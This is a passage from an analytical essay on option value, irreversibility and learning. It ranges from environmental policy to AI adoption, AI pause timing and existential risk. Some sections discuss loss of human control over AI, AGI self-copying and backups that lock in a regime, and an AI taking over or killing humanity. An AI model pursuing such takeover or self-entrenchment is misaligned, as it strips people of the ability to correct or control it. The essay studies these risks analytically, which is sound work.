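Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, meaning that people's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their wealth does not depend on how rich they are. If w is later wealth and γ is the degree of relative risk aversion, then absolute risk aversion is A = γ/w and absolute prudence is P = (γ + 1)/w. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. The prospect of better information lowers the optimal level of present use when γ is below 1, has no effect when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), and raises it when γ is above 1.

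Suppose that a unit of exposure is either harmless or does damage worth twice as much as the unit, and that society thinks there is a 75% chance that it is harmless. A study would either raise this probability to 90% or lower it to 60%, with equal chances. The table gives the average value of one more unit of later wealth, with its value under no exposure set to 1.

| γ | A | P | Value without study | Value with study | Present use |
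|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/w | 1.5/w | 1.118 | 1.150 | Falls |
| 1 | 1/w | 2/w | 1.000 | 1.000 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 2/w | 3/w | 0.933 | 0.895 | Rises |

People with γ = 2 are more averse to risk than people with γ = 0.5, but only those with γ = 2 should use more of a possibly toxic good because a study is coming. They will change their exposure less in response to the study, so it adds less to the risk they face, and they put more weight on being better off on average.

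Epstein had found the same boundary in a problem without pollution. A person divides wealth among consumption in three periods and will later learn more about the return on savings. Consumption is irreversible, yet expecting this news leads the person to save more only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Above 1, the person saves less, because better investment decisions later reduce the need to save now.

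The values of γ that economists use give the condition little support. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates available in 2000 ran from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Many models of climate and the economy assumed logarithmic utility. A value of 0.5 is near the bottom of the range of estimates, and 2 is not especially high. The common assumption that people become less averse to a gamble of fixed size as they get richer is equivalent to a weaker condition, P ≥ A. Every positive γ satisfies this weaker condition, so accepting the assumption does not establish the stronger one.

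There is also a theoretical argument for P ≥ 2A. Gerard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed measuring risk aversion by −v″/(v′)² instead of A. P ≥ 2A holds exactly when this measure falls as people get richer, which may sound as natural as the usual assumption. But accepting it would still rule out any constant relative risk aversion above 1.

So far, the model has let society cut its exposure without limit in the second period. Gollier and colleagues add irreversibility by requiring c₂ to be at least zero, so that the stock of toxic material can shrink only through natural decay. If better information already justified restraint under the conditions above, it still does. They use simulations to study what happens when it did not. In these, people have a fixed income of 100, and 90% of first-period consumption remains toxic. The simulations vary how far a report shifts the odds between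 two levels of damage that start out equally likely.

With γ = 0.5, present use is 10 when there is no news. A report that moves the odds by 20 percentage points reduces it to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, the report has no effect until it is informative enough for the constraint to matter, and then it reduces present use. With γ = 2, the two forces oppose each other. When a report moves the odds by about 7.5 points, making it slightly more informative reduces present use a little. At about 17.5 points, making it more informative increases present use, even though the damage is irreversible.

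Where damage accumulates, attitudes to risk can determine whether the prospect of learning favours more caution or less, even though waiting can be valuable without any dislike of risk. Gollier and colleagues present this as correcting the widespread belief that economists can analyse irreversibility separately from risk aversion. They also credit Freixas and Laffont with noticing, in *On the Irreversibility Effect* (1984), that the effect can reverse when today's decision directly affects later welfare.

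### When precaution is irreversible too

Precaution may itself require an irreversible commitment. A government worried about climate change can replace coal plants with gas plants or build equipment to capture emissions. If it then learns that warming is less harmful than it feared, it cannot get most of the money back. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, therefore weighs two opposing reasons for restraint. A country may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the investment proves wasted.

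Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion. A government should make a smaller environmental investment at first if it may be unable to reduce it later, and a larger one if it may be unable to increase it. If it may be unable to do either, the initial investment could need to be larger or smaller.

A small example shows how the two can cancel. A government is deciding whether to build a capture plant now or keep emitting. In the next decade, the plant will cost 10. It will avoid damage of 20 if warming is severe and none if warming is mild, and both cases are equally likely. The plant is therefore worth either 10 or −10 in that decade, which averages zero. The government will learn at the start of that decade whether warming is severe or mild.

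If it has built the plant and can resell it at full price, it will keep the plant when warming is severe and sell otherwise, so the news is worth ½ × 10 = 5. If it has not built the plant and past emissions do not persist, it can build when warming is severe, so the news is again worth 5. Irreversibility removes one or both of these gains.

| What the government cannot undo | Value of news if it emits now | Value of news if it builds now | News favours |
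|---|---|---|---|
| Only the emissions | 0 | 5 | Building, by 5 |
| Only the plant | 5 | 0 | Emitting, by 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Both in part | 3 | 1 | Emitting, by 2 |

In the first and third rows, past emissions have already done so much damage that a plant built later would avoid no more damage than it costs. In the last row, a plant built later would still avoid damage of 16, so building it after bad news gains 6 half the time. The government would resell an unwanted plant for 2, also half the time. These figures cover only the value of the news, and the government would still have to add the ordinary costs and benefits of emitting or building in the first decade. But they show that we have to know which commitment leaves less room to respond to news, not just that emissions are irreversible.

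The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change noted in 1995 that firms might have to scrap equipment early whether countries cut emissions rapidly or delayed. Rapid cuts might force firms to scrap equipment that later proves harmless, while delay might require faster cuts later, with the same effect.

The persistence of emissions does not necessarily limit later choices either. In the models, a country cannot emit less than zero. This limit affects today's decision only if the country might later want to remove gas from the air, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely. They thought the main problem with emitting too much now was that people would have to cut emissions heavily later, which is costly but not impossible.

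### What economists have concluded about climate

The prospect of better science may not strengthen the case for cutting emissions immediately, though many advisers on climate policy once assumed it did. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so we cannot use his theorem to settle the question. They derived another condition under which the irreversibility effect does hold. But in the working-paper version, they added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now for most parameter values.

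This result comes from one model from the 1990s and concerns only the effect of learning. A country might have good reason to make large cuts because the expected damage is large. But if it expects to learn more, the result implies that it should cut somewhat less than an otherwise identical country that expects to learn nothing.

In other climate models of the period, learning made little difference, and some people used this to argue for modest cuts over the following decade. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this result may come from the models' assumptions. With logarithmic utility, the wealth and precautionary effects cancel exactly, and if a model also sets no limit on later cuts, learning has no other way to affect the result. The result would then be weak evidence about actual climate policy.

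*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's theorem applies to some problems in which today's decision directly affects later welfare. The effect also holds if information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility. But it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With constant relative risk aversion γ and utility that adds up over time, the willingness to shift consumption is 1/γ, so this exception covers the same people as the high-γ cases above.

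*Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) identifies conditions under which precaution is efficient and explains why it is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. So a country's inaction while it awaits better science does not show that learning favours delay. Gollier and Treich's 2012 survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, accepts that the irreversibility effect supports keeping options open under uncertainty, but concludes that this advice has a weak economic basis because other effects may outweigh the irreversibility effect.

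Some economists think this debate has misidentified the reason for precaution. In *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, Henry and Henry (2002) argue that the principle adopted in international declarations concerns a lack of scientific knowledge, not the expectation that knowledge will improve. The models above all give the planner a definite probability for every outcome, whereas Henry and Henry allow science to give only a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe. They show that, for a wide class of preferences, a planner does worse by refusing to consider actions whose consequences lack settled probabilities. This would support considering costly emissions cuts before the science is conclusive, whatever the sign of the irreversibility effect, but it would not show that the cuts are worth making.

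Expected learning can also affect how climate policy should change over time. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, study the best price on carbon emissions when the harm from warming is unknown and might be very large. They find that the price should grow faster than the economy while past warming has been too slight to reveal the long-run harm, and more slowly once warming starts to reveal it. In their model, the evidence comes from warming itself, so policymakers would get no more of it if warming stopped.

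## When the facts can be learned only by acting

The basic model of waiting assumes that information arrives whether or not the river authority builds anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning". They call learning by acting "dependent learning", and it can make acting better than waiting.

In the earlier example of a project that pays 4 or nothing, with β at 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and building now is worth 1. But if nobody can tell how a dam will perform until it is running, waiting is worth only 0.9, and the authority should build now.

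This authority cannot use what it learns, because by then it has already flooded the valley. Learning by acting gives it a further reason to act only if it can take a smaller step first and leave the rest of the decision open. Freeman, and separately J. R. Miller and F. Lad, showed in 1984 that if only development can reveal its own effects, it is best to develop at least a small part of the site. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, an authority should either develop the whole site or build the smallest thing it can and then decide about the rest.

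Fisher and Hanemann accept this reasoning but doubt that it often applies. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But in most cases for which economists use quasi-option value, the main uncertainty is about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without flooding the valley. The research may not be worth its price, but paying for it is a separate decision from building the dam. Fisher and Hanemann add that even where learning requires development, the right amount of development depends on how quickly information accumulates as the project grows.

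### The value of a test

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, let the chance of learning rise with the size of the step. Someone who fells a few trees learns little about whether a species will die out, and someone who fells a large part of the forest learns more. They define *testing value* as the gain from being able to learn by acting as well as by waiting:

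testing value = value of the best plan with both sources of news − value of the best plan with waiting alone.

For example, suppose a landowner can clear any share of a forest. Each unit left standing costs 0.3 in lost profit today. Later it will turn out to be worth either 1 more or 1 less than cleared land, with equal probability, and the owner can still clear it then. There is a 20% chance researchers will discover which in time. This makes each standing unit worth 0.2 × ½ × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.3, so the owner should clear everything now.

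Suppose that clearing can also reveal the answer, with a probability equal to the share cleared. If the owner clears 75% of the forest, the chance that neither source reveals the answer is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The chance of learning is then 80%, so each remaining unit is worth 0.4. The owner gains 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.025 by keeping a quarter of the forest. No other share gives a larger gain, so the testing value is 0.025.

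In this example, the owner clears less of the forest because clearing provides information. Attanasi and Montesano report that the same can happen in their model. Waiting value alone always leads to full development or none, but testing value often leads to partial development because information is useful only for the land that is still intact.

They also find that testing value can rise with the chance that news will arrive anyway. In the forest example, it doubles to 0.05 if the researchers have a 60% chance of success. Above 60% it falls, because the owner would then keep the forest standing just to wait for the researchers.

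### Two models of adopting a new technology

Economists who study artificial intelligence disagree about which kind of learning to assume. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, in their example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

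Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Every year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, so μ falls over time:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, if there is one. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology when

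extra output now > μλ × chance of being unable to switch back × value of the lasting loss.

More sectors pass this test as μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Those in which a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. Adoption is therefore gradual, and under weak conditions it speeds up over time. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and half of the sectors using the new one would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

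A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities and, in sectors that cannot switch back, never ends. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's loss if the loss grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. These multiples would be much smaller if people could eventually repair the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

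Their formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or about 9 years at the faster one. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society would learn whether the technology was dangerous during this time even though nobody was using it. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from early adopters to future work.

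Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If it is harmful, the regulator finds out in the first period with probability x₁, the rate of adoption, so a regulator who allows no adoption learns nothing.

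If adoption is reversible, the regulator can allow full adoption, find out for certain whether the technology is harmful, and withdraw it if so. With μ again standing for the probability of harm, this is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b.

The last term is the benefit of continuing in the second period if the technology is safe. Full adoption is worthwhile if μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from his payoffs.) If b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9, a regulator who expects to learn nothing should allow adoption only if μ is below 33%. Learning from use raises that threshold to 49%.

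If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who will expand to full adoption unless harm appears can expect

(x₁ + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁).

The second part is the value of learning. It is zero when x₁ is 0, because the regulator learns nothing, and when x₁ is 1, because nothing is left to decide. It is largest when half of the possible adoption happens in the first period.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it implies that researchers could discover the harm without any adoption. The table shows the best first-period adoption rate for the same values of b, d and β if laboratory tests have a 60% chance of detecting a real harm.

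| Can adoption be reversed? | Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use | Lab learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No | 30% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| No | 35% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

Irreversibility is a reason for restraint whether the regulator learns from use or from laboratory tests. A regulator who would otherwise have allowed full adoption should allow 59% adoption if learning requires use, and none if laboratory tests are enough. But a slightly more pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise have allowed no adoption, should allow some to learn from it. Gans's conclusion that learning generally favours faster adoption therefore applies most clearly to reversible technologies, and to irreversible ones only if the regulator starts out pessimistic.

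The disagreement comes down to whether we can discover a harm without widespread use. Neither paper estimates how often this is possible. To find out, we could record whether people first noticed the harms of earlier technologies in tests, in small trials or after general release. It would also help to know how much faster people found these harms as use grew.

Whether the facts can be learned only by acting probably depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work when the same processes operate in the laboratory and outside it, and notes that regulators already test drugs and many physical products before approving them. Tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behaviour only once a whole population uses it.

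Some harms may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for this by combining learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In their model, a firm decides how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The firm gains more than society does or bears less of the harm, and the regulator does not know exactly what the firm is learning.

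Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping scale and revising the cap as news arrives. The cap equals the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A firm that stays below the cap does so because it may soon receive bad news, and its caution benefits society too. However, the right cap depends on how the regulator learns, so this result does not settle Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman.

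### Commit, pilot or wait

Suppose a river authority can build a dam for $100 million. If the fish downstream can cope with a regulated river, the dam will bring benefits of $400 million. If they cannot, the loss of the fishery will cancel out those benefits. The two cases are equally likely, and no survey can reveal which is true. The authority could build the dam now, wait one period, or run a pilot by spending $15 million on a low weir, which would show before the next period how the fish respond. The discount factor is 0.9.

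| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −100 + ½ × 400 | 100 |
| Wait | 0.9 × (−100 + ½ × 400) | 90 |
| Pilot | −15 + 0.9 × ½ × (400 − 100) | 120 |

The pilot is the best option because it spares the authority from spending $100 million on a useless dam. It would remain the best option at any cost below $35 million. But if the chance that the facts would emerge without the pilot were more than two-thirds, the authority should wait, since it could probably get the same information for free.

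These figures assume that the weir does no harm, gives a perfectly reliable result and leaves the authority free to stop. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows how much each matters.

Suppose the weir itself damages the fishery if the fish turn out to be vulnerable. The pilot is still the best choice if this damage is below $40 million. A pilot cannot limit harm if the harm spreads beyond the trial site or if a single failure can cause all of it.

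The authority must also be able to learn something about the dam from the weir. If the weir's result is right only 80% of the time, the pilot is worth $84 million, which is less than committing immediately. The result needs to be right about 89% of the time for the pilot to be the best choice. This requirement can conflict with limiting harm, because fish may get past a low weir that does them little damage but not a dam. Similarly, Acemoglu and Lensman discuss a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt a technology while the others wait. This limits harm, but success in the safest sectors may be weak evidence about the most dangerous ones.

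Finally, the authority must be able to stop if the pilot's results are bad. By the time they arrive, it may have hired builders and promised water to farmers. If there is more than about a 44% chance that it will build the dam despite a bad result, it should commit now instead of paying for a pilot. Gans describes a related problem in AI. When harms appear, developers may already have advanced so far with one design that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible.

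Small flaws in a pilot can add up. Suppose the weir gives the correct result 95% of the time, does $20 million of damage if the fish are vulnerable, and leaves a 20% chance that the authority will build despite a bad result. The pilot would still be the best choice with any one of these flaws, but with all three it is worth about $94 million, and committing immediately is better.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies the same three choices to a company that is considering an AI system. His pilots have a different purpose, which is to build skills that the company can use later. The profit from using AI depends on the company's skill multiplied by the quality of the technology. A company that deploys a system now earns profits immediately, but its system captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements. A company that waits or runs a pilot can see how good the technology becomes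 before deciding whether to deploy it. A pilot is better than waiting only if

cost of the pilot < β × expected increase in the later payoff.

In Tewari's example, a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. The technology's quality is 1 today. If its expected later quality is 1.4, the pilot adds only about 0.02 to the value of waiting, which is less than it costs. The pilot adds about 0.22 if the expected quality is 1.8, and about 0.69 if it is 2.4.

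When expected quality is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and deploying now is worth −0.098. If ρ is 0.8, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. A company that can easily upgrade its system therefore has less reason to run a pilot first. If future quality is more uncertain but its average is the same, a pilot or waiting is worth more, but the value of deploying now does not change.

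Tewari's model treats the amount a company learns as known in advance and leaves out harm to anyone else, so it supports pilots as a way to build skills, not to discover dangers. His numbers are not estimates, and he discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI. But his practical advice also applies to pilots that test for harm. He recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead to full deployment and which to abandonment, because a pilot without such a rule can continue indefinitely.

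### When to pause

Proposals to pause AI development raise the same question about what people would learn in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at almost every cognitive task. He considers the danger that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Safety research reduces this danger, and the knowledge it produces continues to protect people as models become more capable.

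Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If development resumes on the same path after a pause, the hazard that each month of a short pause removes is

mA − w.

Here m is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from existing models while development is halted. The formula includes only danger, and Gan separately reports the services that customers lose.

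His numerical scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for slowing frontier AI. In it, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so A starts at about 1.386. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 of hazard. A later pause helps less, because less hazard lies ahead and the existing models are more dangerous. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good. If the developer does no dedicated safety research during the pause, that point comes about a month earlier.

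The case for pausing early is weaker if researchers can learn more from more capable models, which is a form of learning by acting. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research. In his main scenario, the best time to start is immediately, and the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. But if half of what researchers learn at the start also becomes obsolete by the end, it is best to start around month 9. A pause that starts then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for one that starts immediately, so the gain from waiting is small even under assumptions that favour a later pause.

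A regulator may also want to limit the danger at every moment, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach. Gan tests a monthly hazard limit of 0.15, again assuming that productivity rises and knowledge becomes partly obsolete. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy it. In an earlier pause, researchers learn too little of lasting use to protect the final models. A later pause starts after the developer has exceeded the limit.

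These results depend on how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan chooses m so that a one-year pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%. The 40% figure is one of the AI Futures Project's judgments about what regulation could achieve, so it is not independent evidence that a pause would work.

If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and the formula would count only the extra exposure to existing models. However, the formula assumes that development resumes at its old pace. If developers keep acquiring computing power during the pause, they may move through the later, more dangerous stages faster and so spend less time in them. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start then reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, while one that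 starts after about month 13 increases it. The benefit of the early pause depends on his assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when developers make it faster.

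## Option value and the long-run future of humanity

Some philosophers argue that we should prevent human extinction even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. Their argument resembles the case for leaving a valley dry:

1. Nobody can undo extinction.
2. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more about what is valuable and where their civilisation is heading.
3. If they find that the future is going badly, they can change course.
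4. So survival is worth securing, even for someone who is unsure whether the future will be good.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts from our uncertainty about values. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was badly flawed. Bostrom concludes that we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This requires preventing any *existential catastrophe*, an event that either wipes out intelligent life from Earth before its time or permanently ruins most of its chances of a good future.

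In his version of the argument, Bostrom wants humanity not only to survive but also to gain better judgement, more technology and a greater ability to solve global coordination problems, without corrupting its values. He compares our present condition to a rocket in midair. The rocket could save fuel and hover for a while, but it would then crash, so it should burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Keeping humanity's options open may likewise require large and risky changes.

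In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz focus the argument on the decision whether to settle space, because most of the beings who might ever live would live in futures with space settlement. If our descendants conclude that settling space would do more harm than good, they can refrain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a perfect estimate of the future's expected value would already include this option, but they discuss it separately because it is easy to overlook.

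The philosopher Toby Ord proposes setting aside a period for the learning in step 2. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) observes that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries, but that serious injustices remain, including those we inflict on billions of farmed animals. If moral views have changed this much, we can reasonably expect them to change again.

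*What is existential security* quotes the three phases of Ord's strategy from his book. Humanity first reaches a state where existential risk is low and stays low, then reflects on what to do, and finally sets out to achieve its potential. The risk has to be extremely low because the reflection could take a very long time, and even a small yearly chance of catastrophe adds up. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for the length of the reflection that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

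### Would people in a bad future change course?

The main objection concerns step 3. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and act together on their conclusions. If they had both, their world would probably not have become so bad. The post is mainly about *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

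We can write the value of the option as a product:

value of the option = chance of a bad future × chance that its inhabitants would correct it × gain from correcting it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad future, and correcting it would gain 100 units of value. If its inhabitants would correct it 80% of the time, the option to correct it is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 units. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the option is worth 1 unit.

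This difference can decide whether survival is worth securing. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future with probability 0.8 is worth 20, and a bad future with probability 0.2 is worth −100. Without any chance of correction, survival is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. Adding an option worth 16 raises this to 12, but an option worth 1 raises it only to −3. With these figures, the argument gives an undecided person reason to secure survival only if the inhabitants of a bad future would correct it more than 20% of the time.

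The formula should use the chance that people could and would correct a serious mistake in a bad future, because only the bad futures need correcting. It is easy to use the chance across all futures by mistake. Suppose the chance is almost 99% in good futures, 5% in bad ones, and about 80% overall. Using the overall figure gives 16, but the correct answer is 1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept much of this objection. Future people would make a better decision about space than we could only if they had better values, a better understanding of the consequences or a greater willingness to act on moral reasons. They would refrain from settling space only if they passed a threshold in all three respects and resisted strong economic incentives. A civilisation that improved somewhat in each respect but stayed below the threshold would not use the option.

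The treatment of farmed animals suggests that this threshold may be high. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, limited data indicate that most people around the world express concern for farm animals, yet meat consumption per head has risen for more than fifty years. The trend may still reverse, and plant-based or lab-grown meat could make that easier, but the rise so far shows that people can recognise a harm for a long time without stopping it.

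Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the objection with made-up values for settling space. In their example, careful reflection could lead us either to a view that focuses on preventing bad things or to a balanced view that also values creating good ones. The people in control could either be indifferent to what we care about or share our considered values. The four combinations are equally likely.

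| View we would reach on reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good people would refrain from settling space if they held the first view, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5. If indifferent people would also refrain whenever the result was negative, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. So the option has less than a tenth of the value it could have, and most of the rest lies in the cell worth −100, where nobody in control would want to use the option.

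They also built a model in which the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units. The option was worth 0.07 in this model. If the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22. By that comparison, the modelled option is less weak than the one in the table, but both figures depend on assumptions about future people that nobody can test.

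The post also quotes two writers on how people might lose the ability to change course. Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, not from plans adopted after years of careful thought. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it much harder to coordinate. AI systems might also permanently disempower humans.

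The post explicitly denies that these points are an argument for extinction, and it recommends putting some effort into improving the future humanity would have if it survived.

### What defenders can still claim

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the option to refrain from settling space is very unlikely to have negative value, because that would require future people to refrain for moral reasons in exactly the cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead. This supports counting the option as a benefit, even if a small one, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large enough to change the conclusion of someone who thinks the future is bad on balance.

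How valuable the option is depends on why we are unsure about the future. If we trust future people but do not know which moral view is correct, the option is valuable because they may settle the question and act on the answer. If we doubt that they will care about morality at all, deferring to them gains nothing. Even Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. He notes that some risk of suffering may remain after a long reflection, and that later discoveries may change which risks seem most serious.

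Defenders can also question the assumption that the future would have zero value if humanity went extinct. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that another species might build a civilisation on Earth, or that extraterrestrials might settle our part of the universe. They expect such civilisations to share fewer of our values.

Suppose a pessimist expects humans in space to create 40 units of good and 60 of bad, for a net value of −20. If humans die out, there is a 50% chance that another civilisation takes their place. It would create 50 units of good and bad combined, half as many as humans, with half the ratio of good to bad. That gives 12.5 units of good and 37.5 of bad, for a net value of −25. The expected value of extinction is therefore 0.5 × −25 = −12.5, so the pessimist should consider survival 7.5 units worse than extinction, not 20.

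This reply weakens the pessimist's case without assuming that anyone will change course. It also explains how Brauner and Grosse-Holz can think the option value is fairly small and still conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider. They add that many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and global coordination.

Another reply is that we could try to increase the chance that people in a bad future would correct it. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 5% to 15% triples the value of the option, from 1 to 3. Bostrom already argues for this, since he wants to improve judgement and coordination as well as ensure survival. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who would prevent extinction first and leave everything else to their descendants.

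Preventing extinction and improving the future may overlap in practice. In a *Discussion Thread* from the Effective Altruism Forum's March 2025 debate on the choice between them, one participant doubted that the two were as distinct as people think, arguing that human extinction is very hard to bring about, so much of the policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats that fall short of it. Another thought that the value of a surviving civilisation was probably positive, but not robustly so. These are individual opinions, but they show that people who work on the question still disagreed about the value of survival.

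### Lock-in

Humanity could also lose its options without going extinct, through a lock-in that later generations cannot undo. Bostrom describes a "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops mature technology but irreversibly fails to use it well. For example, machines without consciousness might replace biological minds and build a rich civilisation, so there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. In the formula above, a lock-in to a bad future reduces the chance of correction almost to zero.

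Bostrom can define extinction without deciding what is valuable, but he says that calling a future flawed requires a value judgement. So someone who wants to avoid lock-in because they do not know what is good still has to judge which lock-ins would be bad.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, discusses two ways lock-in could happen, one of which involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Laws and constitutions usually change because the people who enforce them die or change their minds. An AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. A government with such a system might be able to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

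The division of space could also be hard to reverse. A group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the system's resources. If so, the first groups to claim territory could keep it, and their values would remain dominant there.

Earlier events could affect both kinds of lock-in. The paper gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses that time to extend their rule by another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator can make the regime permanent. A regime that historians would normally expect to collapse could therefore have permanent effects if it happened to be in power when AGI arrived.

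The paper considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement, and the technologies it depends on do not yet exist. A sceptic could reply that even world wars and radical changes in values eventually stop mattering, so only extinction has permanent effects.

The paper responds that accepting this would also change what we should do about extinction. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, we should make sure that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI that killed every human but built its own civilisation would meet that condition, so there would be no long-term reason to stop it from taking over. Few people who worry about extinction would welcome that result.

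### Does surviving well enough lead to the best future?

Bostrom recommends that people who want to help humanity as a whole maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that maxipok is a good guide only if likely futures fall into two groups, one near the best and one near worthless. The paper calls this assumption *Dichotomy*. If it holds, almost nothing matters in the long run except which group the future falls into. Otherwise, humanity could avoid catastrophe and still lock in a society much worse than another it could have had.

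To separate these effects, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing useful and x for taking some action. The action's effect is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

An action can add value to the long-run future by making catastrophe less likely or by improving the future that follows if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok counts only the first kind of value.

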